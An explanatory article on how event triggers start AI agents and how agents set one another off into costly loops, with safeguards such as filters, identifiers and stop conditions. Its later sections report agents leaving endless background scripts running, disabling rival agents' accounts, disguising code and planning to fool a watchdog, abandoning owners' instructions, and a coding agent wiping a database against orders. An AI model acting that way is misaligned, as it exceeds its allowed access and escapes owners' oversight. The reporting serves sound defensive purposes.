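# How event triggers start AI agents, and how to keep agents from setting one another off

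## What a trigger is and what losing control means here

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions over several steps, such as sending email, searching a database, placing a phone call or running commands on a computer. Most people know language models from chatbots, which produce nothing until someone types a message. An agent can work that way too, but its owner (the person or organisation that sets it up and answers for it) can also arrange for it to start when something happens elsewhere, such as a customer's email arriving, a file changing or the clock reaching nine. Nobody has to be present when the agent starts, or read what it writes before it goes out.

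Microsoft brought this feature to Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, in November 2024. The announcement, *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2024), promised agents that work in the background, "reacting to events and not just conversation". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of reordering stock, a typical business use. When an item's stock falls below a set level, the agent starts, works through the reordering steps and writes a purchase order into the company's records, without a person opening a conversation at any point.

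### From event to output

An event is something that happens in a connected system, such as an email arriving or a file changing. A trigger is a rule that starts an agent when a given kind of event occurs. The payload is the data about the event that the trigger passes to the agent, and a run is everything the agent does from one trigger firing until it stops. In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Microsoft's *Optimize Power Automate triggers*, for example, calls the event itself the trigger. The distinction matters because an owner can rewrite a rule but usually cannot prevent customers from sending email.

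Microsoft's training exercise *Add Event Triggers* shows the whole chain at an IT help desk. The event is an employee adding an item titled "Unable to connect to VPN" to a list of support tickets. The trigger detects the new item and assembles a payload containing the employee's name and email address, the problem's title, description and priority, and the ticket number. The payload also includes instructions to acknowledge the ticket with a particular email tool and not to wait for input from anyone. In the run that follows, the model reads the payload and the agent's general instructions, selects the tool and writes the text, and the tool sends it. The output is an email telling the employee that the ticket has arrived and that the help desk aims to respond within three working days.

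The trigger is ordinary software that fires whenever its condition holds, and a language model is involved only in the run that follows. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, the agent can select only from actions its author has defined, but the model makes the selection and chooses the wording. An owner can therefore know exactly when a run will start but only roughly what it will produce. The agent in this product also uses its author's login, so it sends and changes things with the author's authority.

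A run can be short, as at the help desk, or long. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the usual pattern inside an agent, in which the model works in repeated rounds: it plans, calls a tool, receives the result and uses it to produce the next step. Each round uses tokens, which are units of text about three quarters of an English word long. Providers commonly measure and bill model use in tokens, and some products add their own units. Microsoft counts each payload a trigger sends as a billable message, so a timer set to fire every ten minutes produces 144 billable messages a day.

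### Between runs

Between runs the model does nothing. Evan Ratliff, a journalist who staffed a start-up called HurumoAI with agents, had hoped they would build the company by themselves. But agents "just sit there unless you trigger them", he said in February 2026 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* He ended up giving them calendar alerts, emails and chat messages as triggers.

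Some platforms also switch off the machine when the agent is idle. *Agyn* (2026) describes a system that creates a computing environment for an agent when a message arrives and, by default, shuts it down after five idle minutes. Only the stored files remain, and the agent restarts with them when the next message arrives.

Agents that seem to run constantly usually depend on a timer, which engineers call a heartbeat. In the version described in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), the timer starts the agent every 30 minutes with a fixed prompt to read the list of standing tasks and carry them out, or report that nothing needs attention. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) found heartbeats and scheduled tasks in the code of companion agents, whose unprompted activity can look like initiative. The term "always-on" is also misleading. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) use it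 for agents whose stored information persists from one task to the next, whether or not they run every second. A model on its own keeps nothing between sessions, so anything that carries over must be stored in a file or database that the next run reads.

Nothing happens between runs unless a run has started ordinary programs that keep going after the model stops. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts, chat and command-line access to a computer, and let twenty researchers try to break them. One researcher asked an agent to keep updating a file and to watch it for signs of going stale. The agent launched two endless background scripts and reported that the setup was complete. Disabling every trigger would have kept that agent from starting again, but it would not have stopped the scripts.

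With that exception, every action an agent takes belongs to a run, and every run starts when an event fires a trigger. People can therefore use records to explain, in part, why an agent acted.

### Two agents and one shared inbox

Microsoft describes event triggers as responding to events external to the agent. Another agent's output counts as external, so agents can set one another off.

Suppose a shop has one inbox for orders and two agents. The reply agent answers customers and puts a copy of each answer in the inbox so that staff can see it. Its trigger fires on any email that arrives in the inbox, except those the agent sent itself. The checking agent reviews the answers and sends its comments to the same inbox. Its trigger fires on any email from the reply agent.

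A customer writes to ask when a parcel will come. What follows might go like this:

1. The customer's email starts the reply agent, which sends an answer and leaves a copy in the inbox.
2. The copy starts the checking agent, which writes that the answer should include the tracking number.
3. The comment is a new email, so it starts the reply agent, which sends a corrected answer.
4. The new copy starts the checking agent, which writes that the answer is now complete.
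5. That comment is an email as well. It starts the reply agent, which writes back to acknowledge it, and the acknowledgement starts the checking agent.

The customer has a full answer after the third run. Each agent follows its instructions throughout, but neither trigger checks whether the question is settled, so the runs continue until one of the models happens to send nothing, the money runs out or a person steps in.

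A trigger graph is a diagram with agents as points and an arrow wherever one agent's output can start another. The shop's graph has two points, with an arrow in each direction. A loop is a path in the graph that leads back to where it began, such as the one from the reply agent to the checking agent and back. Programmers also use "loop" for repetition inside an agent's own code, such as the rounds of planning and tool use within a run. A cascade is a series of runs in which earlier runs start later ones.

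The loop is part of the shop's set-up and exists even on a day when no email comes, while the cascade starts when the customer writes. A cascade can also happen without a loop. If the checking agent wrote its comments to a file that triggers nothing, the customer's email would start two runs and then activity would stop. A loop can also involve a single agent. Without the exception for its own emails, the reply agent's copy of its first answer would start the reply agent again.

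An agent can also repeat itself even when the graph has no such path. Shapira and colleagues told one agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to emails it had already answered because the instruction had no stopping condition. They first told the agent to devise its own way of tracking its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages.

Real graphs have arrows that the owner cannot see. A customer's out-of-office reply can trigger an agent that responds to email, and so can a message from the customer's own agent, which has a different owner and different settings. Part of this problem is older than language models. Two ticket systems that each acknowledge every incoming email will acknowledge each other's acknowledgements. With a language model, the messages also differ each time and read like ordinary correspondence, so a person glancing at the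 inbox may notice nothing odd.

That person lacks the run's lineage, the record of which event and which earlier runs led to it. For the fifth run in the shop, the lineage is the customer's email followed by runs one to four. Each email in the inbox looks plausible, but the lineage shows that they all came from one question about a parcel.

### What counts as losing control

There is no agreed definition of loss of control over AI. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research compared the definitions in use and found that even the two with the broadest backing conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, includes only cases where systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path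 to regaining control". A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would arguably meet the European definition but not the report's, since its user could easily regain control.

For agents started by events, the useful meaning of losing control is closer to the European wording and applies to one owner at a time. An owner has lost control when they can no longer predict, follow or promptly halt what the agents do. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) similarly focuses on what a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain.

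An owner needs to predict only roughly which agents a message will start and when the activity will end. They don't need to foresee the wording of every email, which no owner could do.

Following means being able to tell what is happening as it happens. Shapira and colleagues report a case in which two agents kept answering each other until their owner panicked and took one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more, so they were not in an endless loop. The owner was able to stop the agents but had misread what they were doing.

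The reverse happened to Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking. He clicked a button to book a table, not realising that this would make an AI agent phone the restaurant. He knew exactly what the agent was doing, but it kept calling for two days while he tried to work out how to turn it off.

Losing any one of these abilities counts as losing control, but the ability to halt matters most, because an owner who can stop everything at once can tolerate some surprises. How quickly the owner must be able to stop the agents depends on how fast they act. At one email a minute, a loop that begins at six on Friday evening will produce 3,600 emails by six on Monday morning.

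Agents don't need hostile intent or a drive for power for any of this to happen, though much of the literature is about agents that have them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system. The paper acknowledges that a merely unpredictable system could fit this definition, but it studies only systems that gather resources and resist interference. Its conclusion that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible" is therefore about those systems, and doesn't indicate how often inboxes like the shop's run away. Safety engineers have long analyzed loss of control without considering intent. In the method behind *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), the test is whether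 a system has left the bounds its controls were supposed to enforce.

Most cascades like the shop's would count as "deviation", the lowest level on Stix and colleagues' scale of loss of control. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, is relatively easy to contain, and does economic damage below a threshold of about $1.4 billion. "Loss of control" may sound too grand for a runaway exchange of emails, and Stix and colleagues do worry about people raising false alarms, but their scale includes such events. These cascades can still hurt the people involved, in four main ways.

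- **Cost.** Every run uses tokens or credits, and Ratliff found that his agents could keep chatting about hiking trails until the platform's credits ran out.
- **Blocked services.** Triggers that fire too often can exceed a service's quota, Microsoft warns, and the provider may then slow the service down, which holds up legitimate work too.
- **Unwanted messages to outsiders.** The restaurant that took two days of calls had not agreed to deal with an agent and had no switch to turn it off.
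- **Lasting changes to systems.** Purchase orders, deleted files and background scripts remain after the last run has stopped, and someone has to find them and repair what can be repaired.

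## Setting up triggers for email, chat, phone calls and schedules

An owner who adds a trigger makes four choices: which event fires it, which of those events to exclude, what the payload contains and whose login the agent uses. Together, these choices determine how often the agent runs and how much damage a bad run can do. This section starts with email because anyone who knows the address can create the event.

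### A new email, worked through in Copilot Studio

In Microsoft's *Mission 04*, a training exercise for Copilot Studio, learners build an agent for a recruitment team. Applicants email their CVs, and the team wants the agent to store each one in a database and announce it in a chat channel.

The maker (Microsoft's word for the person who builds the agent) picks the trigger "When a new email arrives" from a list and signs in to the mailbox. Two settings limit the trigger to emails with an attachment and "Application" in the subject. A third setting makes the trigger pass the attachment along.

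Behind the trigger is a flow, a fixed series of steps in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks. A new flow has only two steps, the trigger itself and one that sends a prompt to the agent. The maker adds more between them, so that an email now goes through this sequence:

1. The trigger detects the email and starts the flow.
2. The flow takes each attachment in turn and checks whether it is a PDF, which weeds out the logos in email signatures.
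3. For each PDF, the flow creates a database row with the file name, the sender's address, the date and the first 2,000 characters of the email's text, and uploads the PDF to it.
4. The flow sends the agent a prompt containing the row's ID, title and number, with an instruction to pass them to a tool named "Notify Teams Applicant channel".
5. The agent hands the task to a second agent beneath it, which calls the tool. The tool is another flow. It posts a card in the team's channel with a link to the CV and a review date three days away, then returns the word "Finished".

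The models only pass on three values and put them into the tool's inputs. The applicant's letter goes into the database without passing through a model, and the file name is the only text in the payload that the applicant wrote.

The number of runs depends partly on how the flow handles multiple emails and attachments. When several emails arrive together, the trigger may run the flow only once by default, so the exercise turns on the Split On setting, which runs the flow separately for each email. The step that sends the prompt is also inside the loop over attachments, so an applicant who attaches a CV and a reference as separate PDFs causes two prompts and two announcements.

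The trigger and its connections use the maker's account. Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* warns that people may use the agent to reach data and systems they aren't authorized to open, and Copilot Studio shows the maker a similar warning before publication. Before publication, the agent doesn't react to emails automatically. To test it, the maker sends an email, selects it from a list of recent events and starts the run by hand. After publication, every matching email starts the agent.

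OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent on one's own machine, handles email in almost the opposite way. The setup in OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* gives the model the sender, subject, preview and full text, along with an instruction to summarize the email and not follow any links or instructions inside it. The agent that reads the email can't open files, browse the web or run commands, and OpenClaw delivers the summary only if the owner turns delivery on. The recruitment agent, by contrast, can post to a channel but receives almost none of the email. An agent that answers customers needs to both read full emails and send messages, which makes it harder to secure than either of these.

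### Chat messages and phone calls

Chat triggers differ mainly in how much of the activity in a conversation fires them. For the chat service Slack, Langdock's *Integration Trigger* lists a new message in a channel, a direct message, a particular emoji reaction and a person joining a channel. The owner can restrict these to certain channels or people. The payload usually holds the text, the sender, the channel and a reference to the thread, so the agent can reply in the right place or take the matter elsewhere. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of adding triggers to a company's agent, describes an emoji that turns any thread into a ticket and routes it to a team. The author says the routing is imperfect but much better than the average employee's.

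Triggering an agent with an emoji or a mention has the advantage that it runs only when somebody asks for it. If a channel gets 300 messages a day, an agent triggered by every message runs 300 times a day, even if it rarely replies. It can also trigger itself unless the trigger excludes its own posts.

An incoming call fires a trigger when the phone rings or when the system answers. Dimedove, which makes workflow software, lets the owner limit this trigger to one phone number. Without a filter, it fires on calls to anyone in the team. At that point the payload typically holds only the caller's number, the number they dialled and the time. The rest arrives as speech during the run, so no filter can check what the caller wants before the model is on the line. The agent can talk, look up an order, transfer the call to a person or write a note afterwards. If the owner only needs the note, it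 is better to trigger on a transcript of the finished call, which ordinary software can filter like an email.

### Changed files and records

A file or record trigger fires when someone adds, edits or deletes an item in a shared folder, spreadsheet or database. The payload may contain the whole item or only enough to find it. In an example from Nous Research's *Automation Templates*, the company's agent, Hermes, reviews proposed software changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. The payload holds the proposal's number, title and author, the project's name and a link to the changed lines. Hermes checks the changes for security, performance and quality, and its review appears as a comment on the proposal.

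Agents often write their results back to the place where the event happened, so it matters which types of change fire the trigger. If an agent reads a new row and fills in that row's "category" column, a trigger that fires only on added rows won't fire again. One of Microsoft's triggers fires when a row is "added, modified or deleted", so the agent's own edit would fire it again. Writing the category to a separate table with no trigger avoids the problem.

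### Direct calls from other agents

One agent can also start another without using an inbox or file. In the recruitment example, the tool's flow begins with a trigger named "When an agent calls the flow" and takes three text fields. The calling model fills them in, and the flow returns its result to the caller, which can then continue. Other products pass a free-form message. *Lindy Core Workflow B*, Agent Skills' third-party guide to the agent-building service Lindy, lists a message from another agent as a trigger, with a filter for the sender.

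These connections are the easiest arrows to find when drawing a trigger graph, because they appear in the agents' settings. But the owner may not have set them up. In OpenClaw, agents can access one another by default, and an owner who doesn't want this has to turn it off or name the permitted pairs.

### Timers, heartbeats and scheduled jobs

A timer can fire even if nothing has happened. Its payload is just the instruction that the owner wrote in advance, so the agent has to look for work. Some timers are set relative to another event. Lindy's *Triggers* describes an offset for calendar events. Setting it to minus 30 starts an agent half an hour before a meeting so it can prepare notes.

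OpenClaw's heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or 48 times a day. In the version that Shapira and colleagues used in February 2026, a model that found nothing to do returned a fixed code, which the software discarded. The owner saw nothing, but the run still used tokens. The agents could give themselves work for the next heartbeat by editing its checklist, but they rarely did. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act on their own.

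OpenClaw has since replaced the heartbeat with an ordinary scheduled job. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a first setup now creates a job named "Proactive check". It still runs every 30 minutes unless the model's provider supplies another interval, and it waits until the agent is idle. The owner can restrict it to certain hours, and a window from 08:00 to 22:00 cuts the runs from 48 to 28 a day. The job skips its run if the checklist is empty but goes ahead if the checklist is missing, so an owner can stop the checks permanently by deleting the job but not by deleting the checklist.

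OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five ways to start a job: once at a given time, at a fixed interval, on a calendar pattern, when a particular command finishes, or when a running program prints new lines. The last two are events rather than timers, but the owner sets them up in the same place.

Calendar patterns use a notation called cron, which is compact but easy to get wrong. For example, an owner who wants a job to run at 9 a.m. on the 15th only if it's a Monday might write `0 9 15 * 1`. But the job will run on every 15th and every Monday, usually five or six times a month.

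The owner also chooses whether a job continues an existing conversation or starts a new one. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that in Hermes, a heartbeat runs in the current conversation with its full history, while a scheduled job starts a new session each time. A new session is cheaper to run and carries over fewer old mistakes, but the model starts with no information about what the previous run did. There is also no user present to answer its questions. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* specifies that the final reply of such a run must be the finished work, not a plan or a question.

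Jobs can outlast the reason for them. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that deleting the chat in which an owner asked for a job doesn't delete the job. Agents can create jobs too, although Nous Research prevents Hermes from doing so during a scheduled run, so that jobs can't keep creating more jobs.

### Being notified or checking periodically

Software detects an event in another system either by receiving a notice from that system, called a webhook, or by checking at intervals for changes, called polling. VoltAgent, a framework for programmers who build agents, receives notices from Slack and GitHub but polls Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and the database service Airtable, according to its *Triggers Overview*. The method depends on the product as much as on the source, since OpenClaw receives notices from Gmail while VoltAgent polls it.

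Notices are fast and cause no work when nothing happens. But they need an address that the other system can reach and a subscription that somebody keeps active, and if a notice goes missing, the agent never starts. Polling finds anything that is still there at the next check, but with a delay. Zapier's *Using Triggers* describes a middle option in which Zapier, a service that connects apps, collects incoming events in a queue and the owner's program takes them out at its own pace. A burst of 500 events then waits in the queue instead of starting 500 runs at once.

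Cost depends more on whether a model does the checking. When VoltAgent polls an inbox, ordinary software checks for new email and starts the agent only if there is some. With a heartbeat, the model does the checking. For an inbox that receives three emails a day, the model would run three times a day with polling and 48 times with a heartbeat.

### Filtering before or after the model reads the event

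An owner who wants an agent to ignore newsletters can write that into its instructions or put a filter on the trigger. With the instruction, each newsletter still starts a run that uses tokens, and the model reads the text and may misjudge it. A filter stops the newsletter before a run starts. Lindy's filters can require a particular label on an email, and owners can combine conditions with "and" and "or".

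A filter can also be a short script. In OpenClaw, a script can check something as often as every 30 seconds, compare the result with the last one it saved, and start the model only if the result has changed. OpenClaw's example watches the automatic tests on a proposed software change and calls the agent when any test result changes. Some jobs don't need a model at all. Nous Research's *Script-Only Cron Jobs* recommends a plain script for warnings such as a disk filling up, where the script's output is already the message. OpenClaw can also offer to replace an agent's job with a script if the job's run history shows that the agent only ever compares one number with a limit.

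Strict filters fail silently. The recruitment trigger ignores an email with the subject "CV for the engineering post", and neither the applicant nor the team is told. Microsoft also offers a faster filter that tests for a PDF before the flow starts, but it checks only the first attachment. If a signature logo comes first, the CV never reaches the database. Scripts can fail silently too. If a script counts a failed check as "no change", the agent stays quiet and everything looks fine. It therefore makes sense to filter on clear facts, such as the wrong folder, leave judgments to the model, and keep a list of rejected events for a person to review occasionally.

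### One run per event or one per batch

Starting a separate run for each email keeps one customer's text out of another's run, and an error in one run doesn't affect the others. It also makes lineage simpler, since each run traces back to a single email. OpenClaw sets up Gmail this way, with one run per email for up to 200 emails in a batch.

A batch uses fewer runs and lets the model connect related events. If a customer sends a complaint and, two minutes later, the photo they forgot to attach, the first of two separate runs may ask for a photo that has already arrived. Batches also suit sources that produce many small events. When OpenClaw watches a program's output, it collects lines until the program has been quiet for a quarter of a second, and any lines that arrive during a run wait together for the next one. A crash that prints a thousand error lines therefore starts a handful of runs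 at most.

### Whose permissions apply

Until the summer of 2026, event triggers in Copilot Studio could use only the maker's login. If a head of personnel built the recruitment agent, it would run with that person's access whenever an outsider sent an email that matched the trigger. In a notice reposted by the IT company itelio, Microsoft announced a preview from 30 July 2026 of triggers that use the login of the person the agent is working for. Existing triggers still use the maker's login, so one organisation may well have both kinds. In its roadmap, Microsoft (2026) plans to move the sharing of such agents out of preview in January 2027.

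On 25 August, Microsoft gave administrators another control, which blocks all of an agent's tools from using the maker's credentials. It is off by default, according to itelio's copy of the announcement. New agents also receive their own identity in Microsoft's directory of accounts. Collab365's *Copilot Studio agents now receive Entra identities* explains that administrators can use these identities to see which agents exist and to review and restrict what they can access.

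Running an agent under the user's login instead of the maker's changes whose access is at risk, but doesn't necessarily reduce the risk, because many users can delete files and send email to anyone. OpenClaw ties a job to its owner's access and stops the next scheduled run if that owner's account no longer exists. A job that an agent creates can use only the tools the agent had when it created the job. For an agent that answers one inbox, the safest choice is usually a separate account that can open that inbox and little else.

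### Retries and duplicate notices

A single event can start two runs even if the owner has set everything up correctly. The system that sends a notice normally waits for confirmation. If the notice starts the agent but the confirmation gets lost, the system sends the notice again, just as it would if the first one had never arrived. The customer then gets two answers, probably in different words, which makes them look like two separate decisions. Polling can cause the same problem, because a program that loses its record of which emails it has already checked will treat old ones as new.

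Retries after a failure can repeat work as well. In OpenClaw, a job that starts when a script detects a change may finish its work but fail to deliver its report. OpenClaw then keeps the old state, so a later check can run the whole job again. A job that reorders stock could then place a second order. OpenClaw doesn't retry failed jobs that watch a program's output, because a retry might duplicate what the first attempt had already done. In Hermes, from Nous Research, an interrupted run stays paused until a person has reviewed it, and the software doesn't automatically resend a message that may already have gone out.

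When the software can't tell whether an action succeeded, it may duplicate the action if it tries again, or leave it undone if it doesn't. Whether it should retry depends on the action. A second meeting reminder does little harm, but a second purchase order costs money.

The usual protection is to give each event an identifier and have ordinary code reject any identifier it has seen before. Email messages normally carry one already. If the code records the identifier before the run and the run crashes, the customer gets no reply. If it records the identifier after the run, a crash between sending the reply and recording the identifier means the customer gets two replies. Passing the identifier to the purchasing system lets it reject a second order for the same event, which removes most of this risk for the most important actions.

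Identifiers don't help with timers, since every check is a new event. OpenClaw's old heartbeat suppressed duplicate messages, but OpenClaw has removed both features and warns owners that "repeated updates can be delivered". A check that runs every half hour could now report the same unpaid invoice 48 times a day. To prevent this, the job needs a record of what it has already reported. OpenClaw gives each job a private note for this, which the agent can read and update during a run.

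### Instructions with no end

The repeated replies in *Agents of Chaos* came from the instruction Shapira and colleagues had written, "check your email and respond when appropriate". Each check covered the same inbox, and the instruction didn't exclude emails that already had a reply, so an email that warranted a reply at one check still warranted one at the next.

Shapira and colleagues needed several days of changes to get their agent's email replies right. Their first fix relied on the model to record its replies and consult that record at every check. The final rule was to answer only unread emails, which the mail system itself keeps track of.

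Checking for unread emails is an imperfect way to find unanswered ones. If a colleague opens an email before the agent checks the inbox, the agent will skip it. The agent will also skip an email that it opened, and so marked as read, during a run that failed before the reply was sent. A label that software adds only after a reply has been sent would be more accurate. But neither marker stops the agent from answering again when the recipient writes back, because the new email is both unread and unanswered. If the recipient is also an agent, it may write back every time and keep the exchange going.

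## Why agents keep answering one another

Agents have kept answering one another at a start-up staffed by agents, in an office shop and in a university experiment. The people involved were mostly trying agents out, so their accounts are no guide to how common the problem is. But the accounts usually include what started and ended each exchange, which helps in judging the likely causes.

### A joke about an offsite

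Evan Ratliff had to give the agents at HurumoAI triggers before they would do anything, but "it's another thing to get them to stop conversing", he said on Clearer Thinking. He had begun building the company in June 2025 with Maty Bohacek, a Stanford student and AI researcher. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes a staff of five agents, two of them co-founders, that could use email, Slack, phone and video calls. If any of the five could start any other, the trigger graph had 20 arrows, one from each agent to each of the other four.

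Ratliff once joked that the team should hold an offsite, a company trip for planning and socialising. Tangermann, in *Company Run Almost Entirely by AI-Generated Employees Descends Into Chaos*, quotes Ratliff's account in WIRED that the joke "instantly became a trigger for a series of tasks". The agent acting as chief technology officer suggested strategy sessions with ocean views. Ratliff left Slack to do other work, but the agents kept planning and used up $30 of the credits he had bought from Lindy, the service they ran on.

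The trade publication R&D World reports that the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours. That is at least one message every 48 seconds on average, at a cost of up to 20 cents each. It also reports that Ratliff shut the agents down, but his own remark that they had "basically talked themselves to death" suggests that the credits ran out. In both accounts, the agents stopped for some reason other than finishing the plan.

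The triggers Ratliff had set up for Slack messages started the agents whether a message was a joke or an instruction, and the models treated this joke as an instruction. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that this was typical. If someone emailed a product suggestion and the agents had the tools to build it, they would start without considering whether it was a good idea.

Ratliff's agents could keep answering one another for hours without a task. In the conversations about hiking trails that ran down his credits, one agent would say where it had supposedly been hiking, another would say it loved that trail, and others would respond. Ratliff now writes limits into the agents' instructions, such as contributing to a conversation only once or twice. With five agents and at most two replies each, a conversation would end after at most ten replies, provided that every agent counts correctly and can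 tell where one conversation stops and the next begins.

### Overnight in the office shop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar problem with only two agents. Its *Project Vend* (2025) describes how an agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with support from the firm Andon Labs. Claudius lost money at first, partly because it gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's boss. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic had created for the two agents.

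Staff sometimes woke to find the agents had been chatting all night. In the excerpt Anthropic published, Cash announces an "ULTIMATE FINAL ACHIEVEMENT" after 12 hours and 47 minutes, with sales up from nothing to $527. Claudius replies that this is the absolute pinnacle, promises an "ultimate final response and conclusion", and repeats Cash's figures in a list. The duration comes from the agents' own messages, so it may be wrong.

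Both messages declare the conversation over, but each is also a new message that the other agent can answer. The two agents in the shop's shared inbox had the same problem with their acknowledgements, although they wrote more soberly. Cash and Claudius had almost stopped discussing business by this point, so running out of business to discuss couldn't end their exchange.

Anthropic eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting", meaning firmer instructions, but the account doesn't include the wording. Ratliff argued on Clearer Thinking that people can't judge such experiments without the full prompt, because one mention of philosophy may turn a long conversation philosophical. His own agents, told to act as start-up employees, talked about start-ups for up to an hour without becoming spiritual.

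His objection applies more to what Cash and Claudius wrote about than to how long they wrote. A hidden instruction might explain the talk of "eternal transcendence". The known set-up partly explains the length, since Claudius had to report to Cash, Cash had to respond with targets and encouragement, and neither role included stopping for the night.

### A channel for agents only

In early 2026, the media company Every gave its employees personal agents built on OpenClaw. Dan Shipper, who hosts the company's podcast, created a Slack channel where the agents could talk to each other. About five agents joined at first, and he describes the result as "super chaotic".

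Late one night, Brandon Gell, the company's chief operating officer, watched as an agent named Pip kept running into an error. Several other agents offered advice and encouragement, including breathing exercises. Shipper thinks the exercises came from an agent whose owner does them regularly and often discusses them with it.

In a shared channel, unlike in an exchange between two agents, several agents can answer the same message. If five agents' triggers all fire on any post by another agent, one agent's post starts four runs, and each reply can start four more. A person who sees that a colleague has already answered usually won't reply too. An agent needs an instruction to hold back, and even then it may have started its own reply before the first one appeared.

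The agents at Every also did useful work together. When one learned to do something new, it could write up the method and pass it to the rest. Gell once asked two agents to combine their instructions for writing product announcements. After some initial confusion, they produced a merged version and saved it. Even so, the company was still working out problems including group-chat etiquette and what it calls the "ant death spiral". The name refers to army ants, which follow the scent of the ants ahead and can end up walking in a circle until they die.

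### Four attempts to start a loop

Shapira and colleagues tried to produce loops deliberately after the false alarm in which a person turned out to be prompting their agents. A researcher who didn't own the agents instructed them through the chat service Discord. The two agents, Ash and Flux, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In the first attempt, the researcher asked Ash to look for recently changed files and to keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, checked at longer and longer intervals for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable, and then stopped.

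In the second attempt, which produced the two endless background scripts, Ash could not escape the loop that way. It had to record each check in the same file it was watching, so each check would change the file. Ash avoided running endlessly itself by launching the scripts, which moved the repetition into ordinary programs. The researcher then asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop later, but it left the two existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

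In the third attempt, Ash contacted Flux to compare notes on their recent projects. Flux's own Discord posts came back to it labelled with its user ID, and it mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly so the supposed copy could compare. Ash correctly described the mistake but did nothing about it. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and ended the conversation.

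In the fourth attempt, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's posts with their thoughts and a follow-up question, and gave them a first question about how agents coordinate. Without being asked, the agents together designed a procedure for coordinating and wrote it up as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. Flux also set up a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

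The two published accounts of this relay differ on how long it lasted. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say that it ran for about an hour on 8 February 2026 and that the agents ended it by stopping their own scheduled jobs. Another version of the paper reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. One passage in that version describes the exchange as still going, while another describes it as ending when the owner intervened.

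One hour is the better-supported figure, because the website gives a date and links to the agents' logs, and the new wording looks like a correction. The nine-day figure might be a count of the days on which Flux's scheduled job was active, but that is a guess. The token count is consistent with both figures, since sixty thousand tokens is about 45,000 words, which two models could write in an hour or over nine days. The versions also differ on who ended the relay, so it is weak evidence that agents stop by themselves.

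### Reacting to changes instead of messages

Agents can also set each other off without exchanging messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model and one server. The server ran a Python program, and each agent had instructions to rewrite it in a different language. None of them knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

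Suppose the first agent installs its version, written in Rust. The second agent, which has been told to use TypeScript, finds the Rust version on the server and replaces it with a TypeScript one. The first agent checks again, finds its version gone and reinstalls it. Each installation is an event that the other agent responds to, even though neither has sent the other a message.

All the models soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. Agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. They disguised some of this code as another agent's work. In one run, an agent using the model Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's watchdog would leave it alone. A watchdog is an ordinary program that checks whether a service is running properly and steps in if it isn't. Once agents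 have installed programs like these, the fight can continue while the models do nothing.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. When agents agreed to a truce, they often left written apologies, removed their hostile code and asked for a person to decide.

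A truce didn't always give the owners what they asked for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their instructions. Mythos models also often locked the other agents out before settling the conflict peacefully. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

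The agents were working throughout the four hours, so the test didn't cover event triggers. But an owner could create the same conflict by setting two agents to start whenever a shared file changes and giving them incompatible instructions. The conflict became so severe because the agents had permissions that an agent answering customers would rarely need. Anthropic says the test was inspired by behaviour it had seen in real deployments.

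In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents competed for space in a queue with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. Each agent had a sensible reason to keep asking, but together they blocked the queue for everyone. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,500.

### Whether an agent can stay silent

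Agents can talk all night because each one responds to what reaches it, and each response gives the other agent something new to respond to. Eagerness to work is a poor explanation, because the agents in *Agents of Chaos* and at HurumoAI otherwise did little without being asked.

Agents keep answering one another partly because a language model produces text from whatever it receives, and in the simplest kind of chat agent, ordinary software posts that text as a reply, even if it is "No response needed". An agent can stay silent only if somebody builds in that option. In OpenClaw's old heartbeat, for example, the option was a fixed code that the software discarded.

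Ash had no such option. During an argument with a researcher about privacy, it announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but responded again whenever someone new addressed it. It could not block messages or halt its own processing. The overnight messages between Cash and Claudius follow the same pattern, since the only way either agent closed the conversation was by posting another message.

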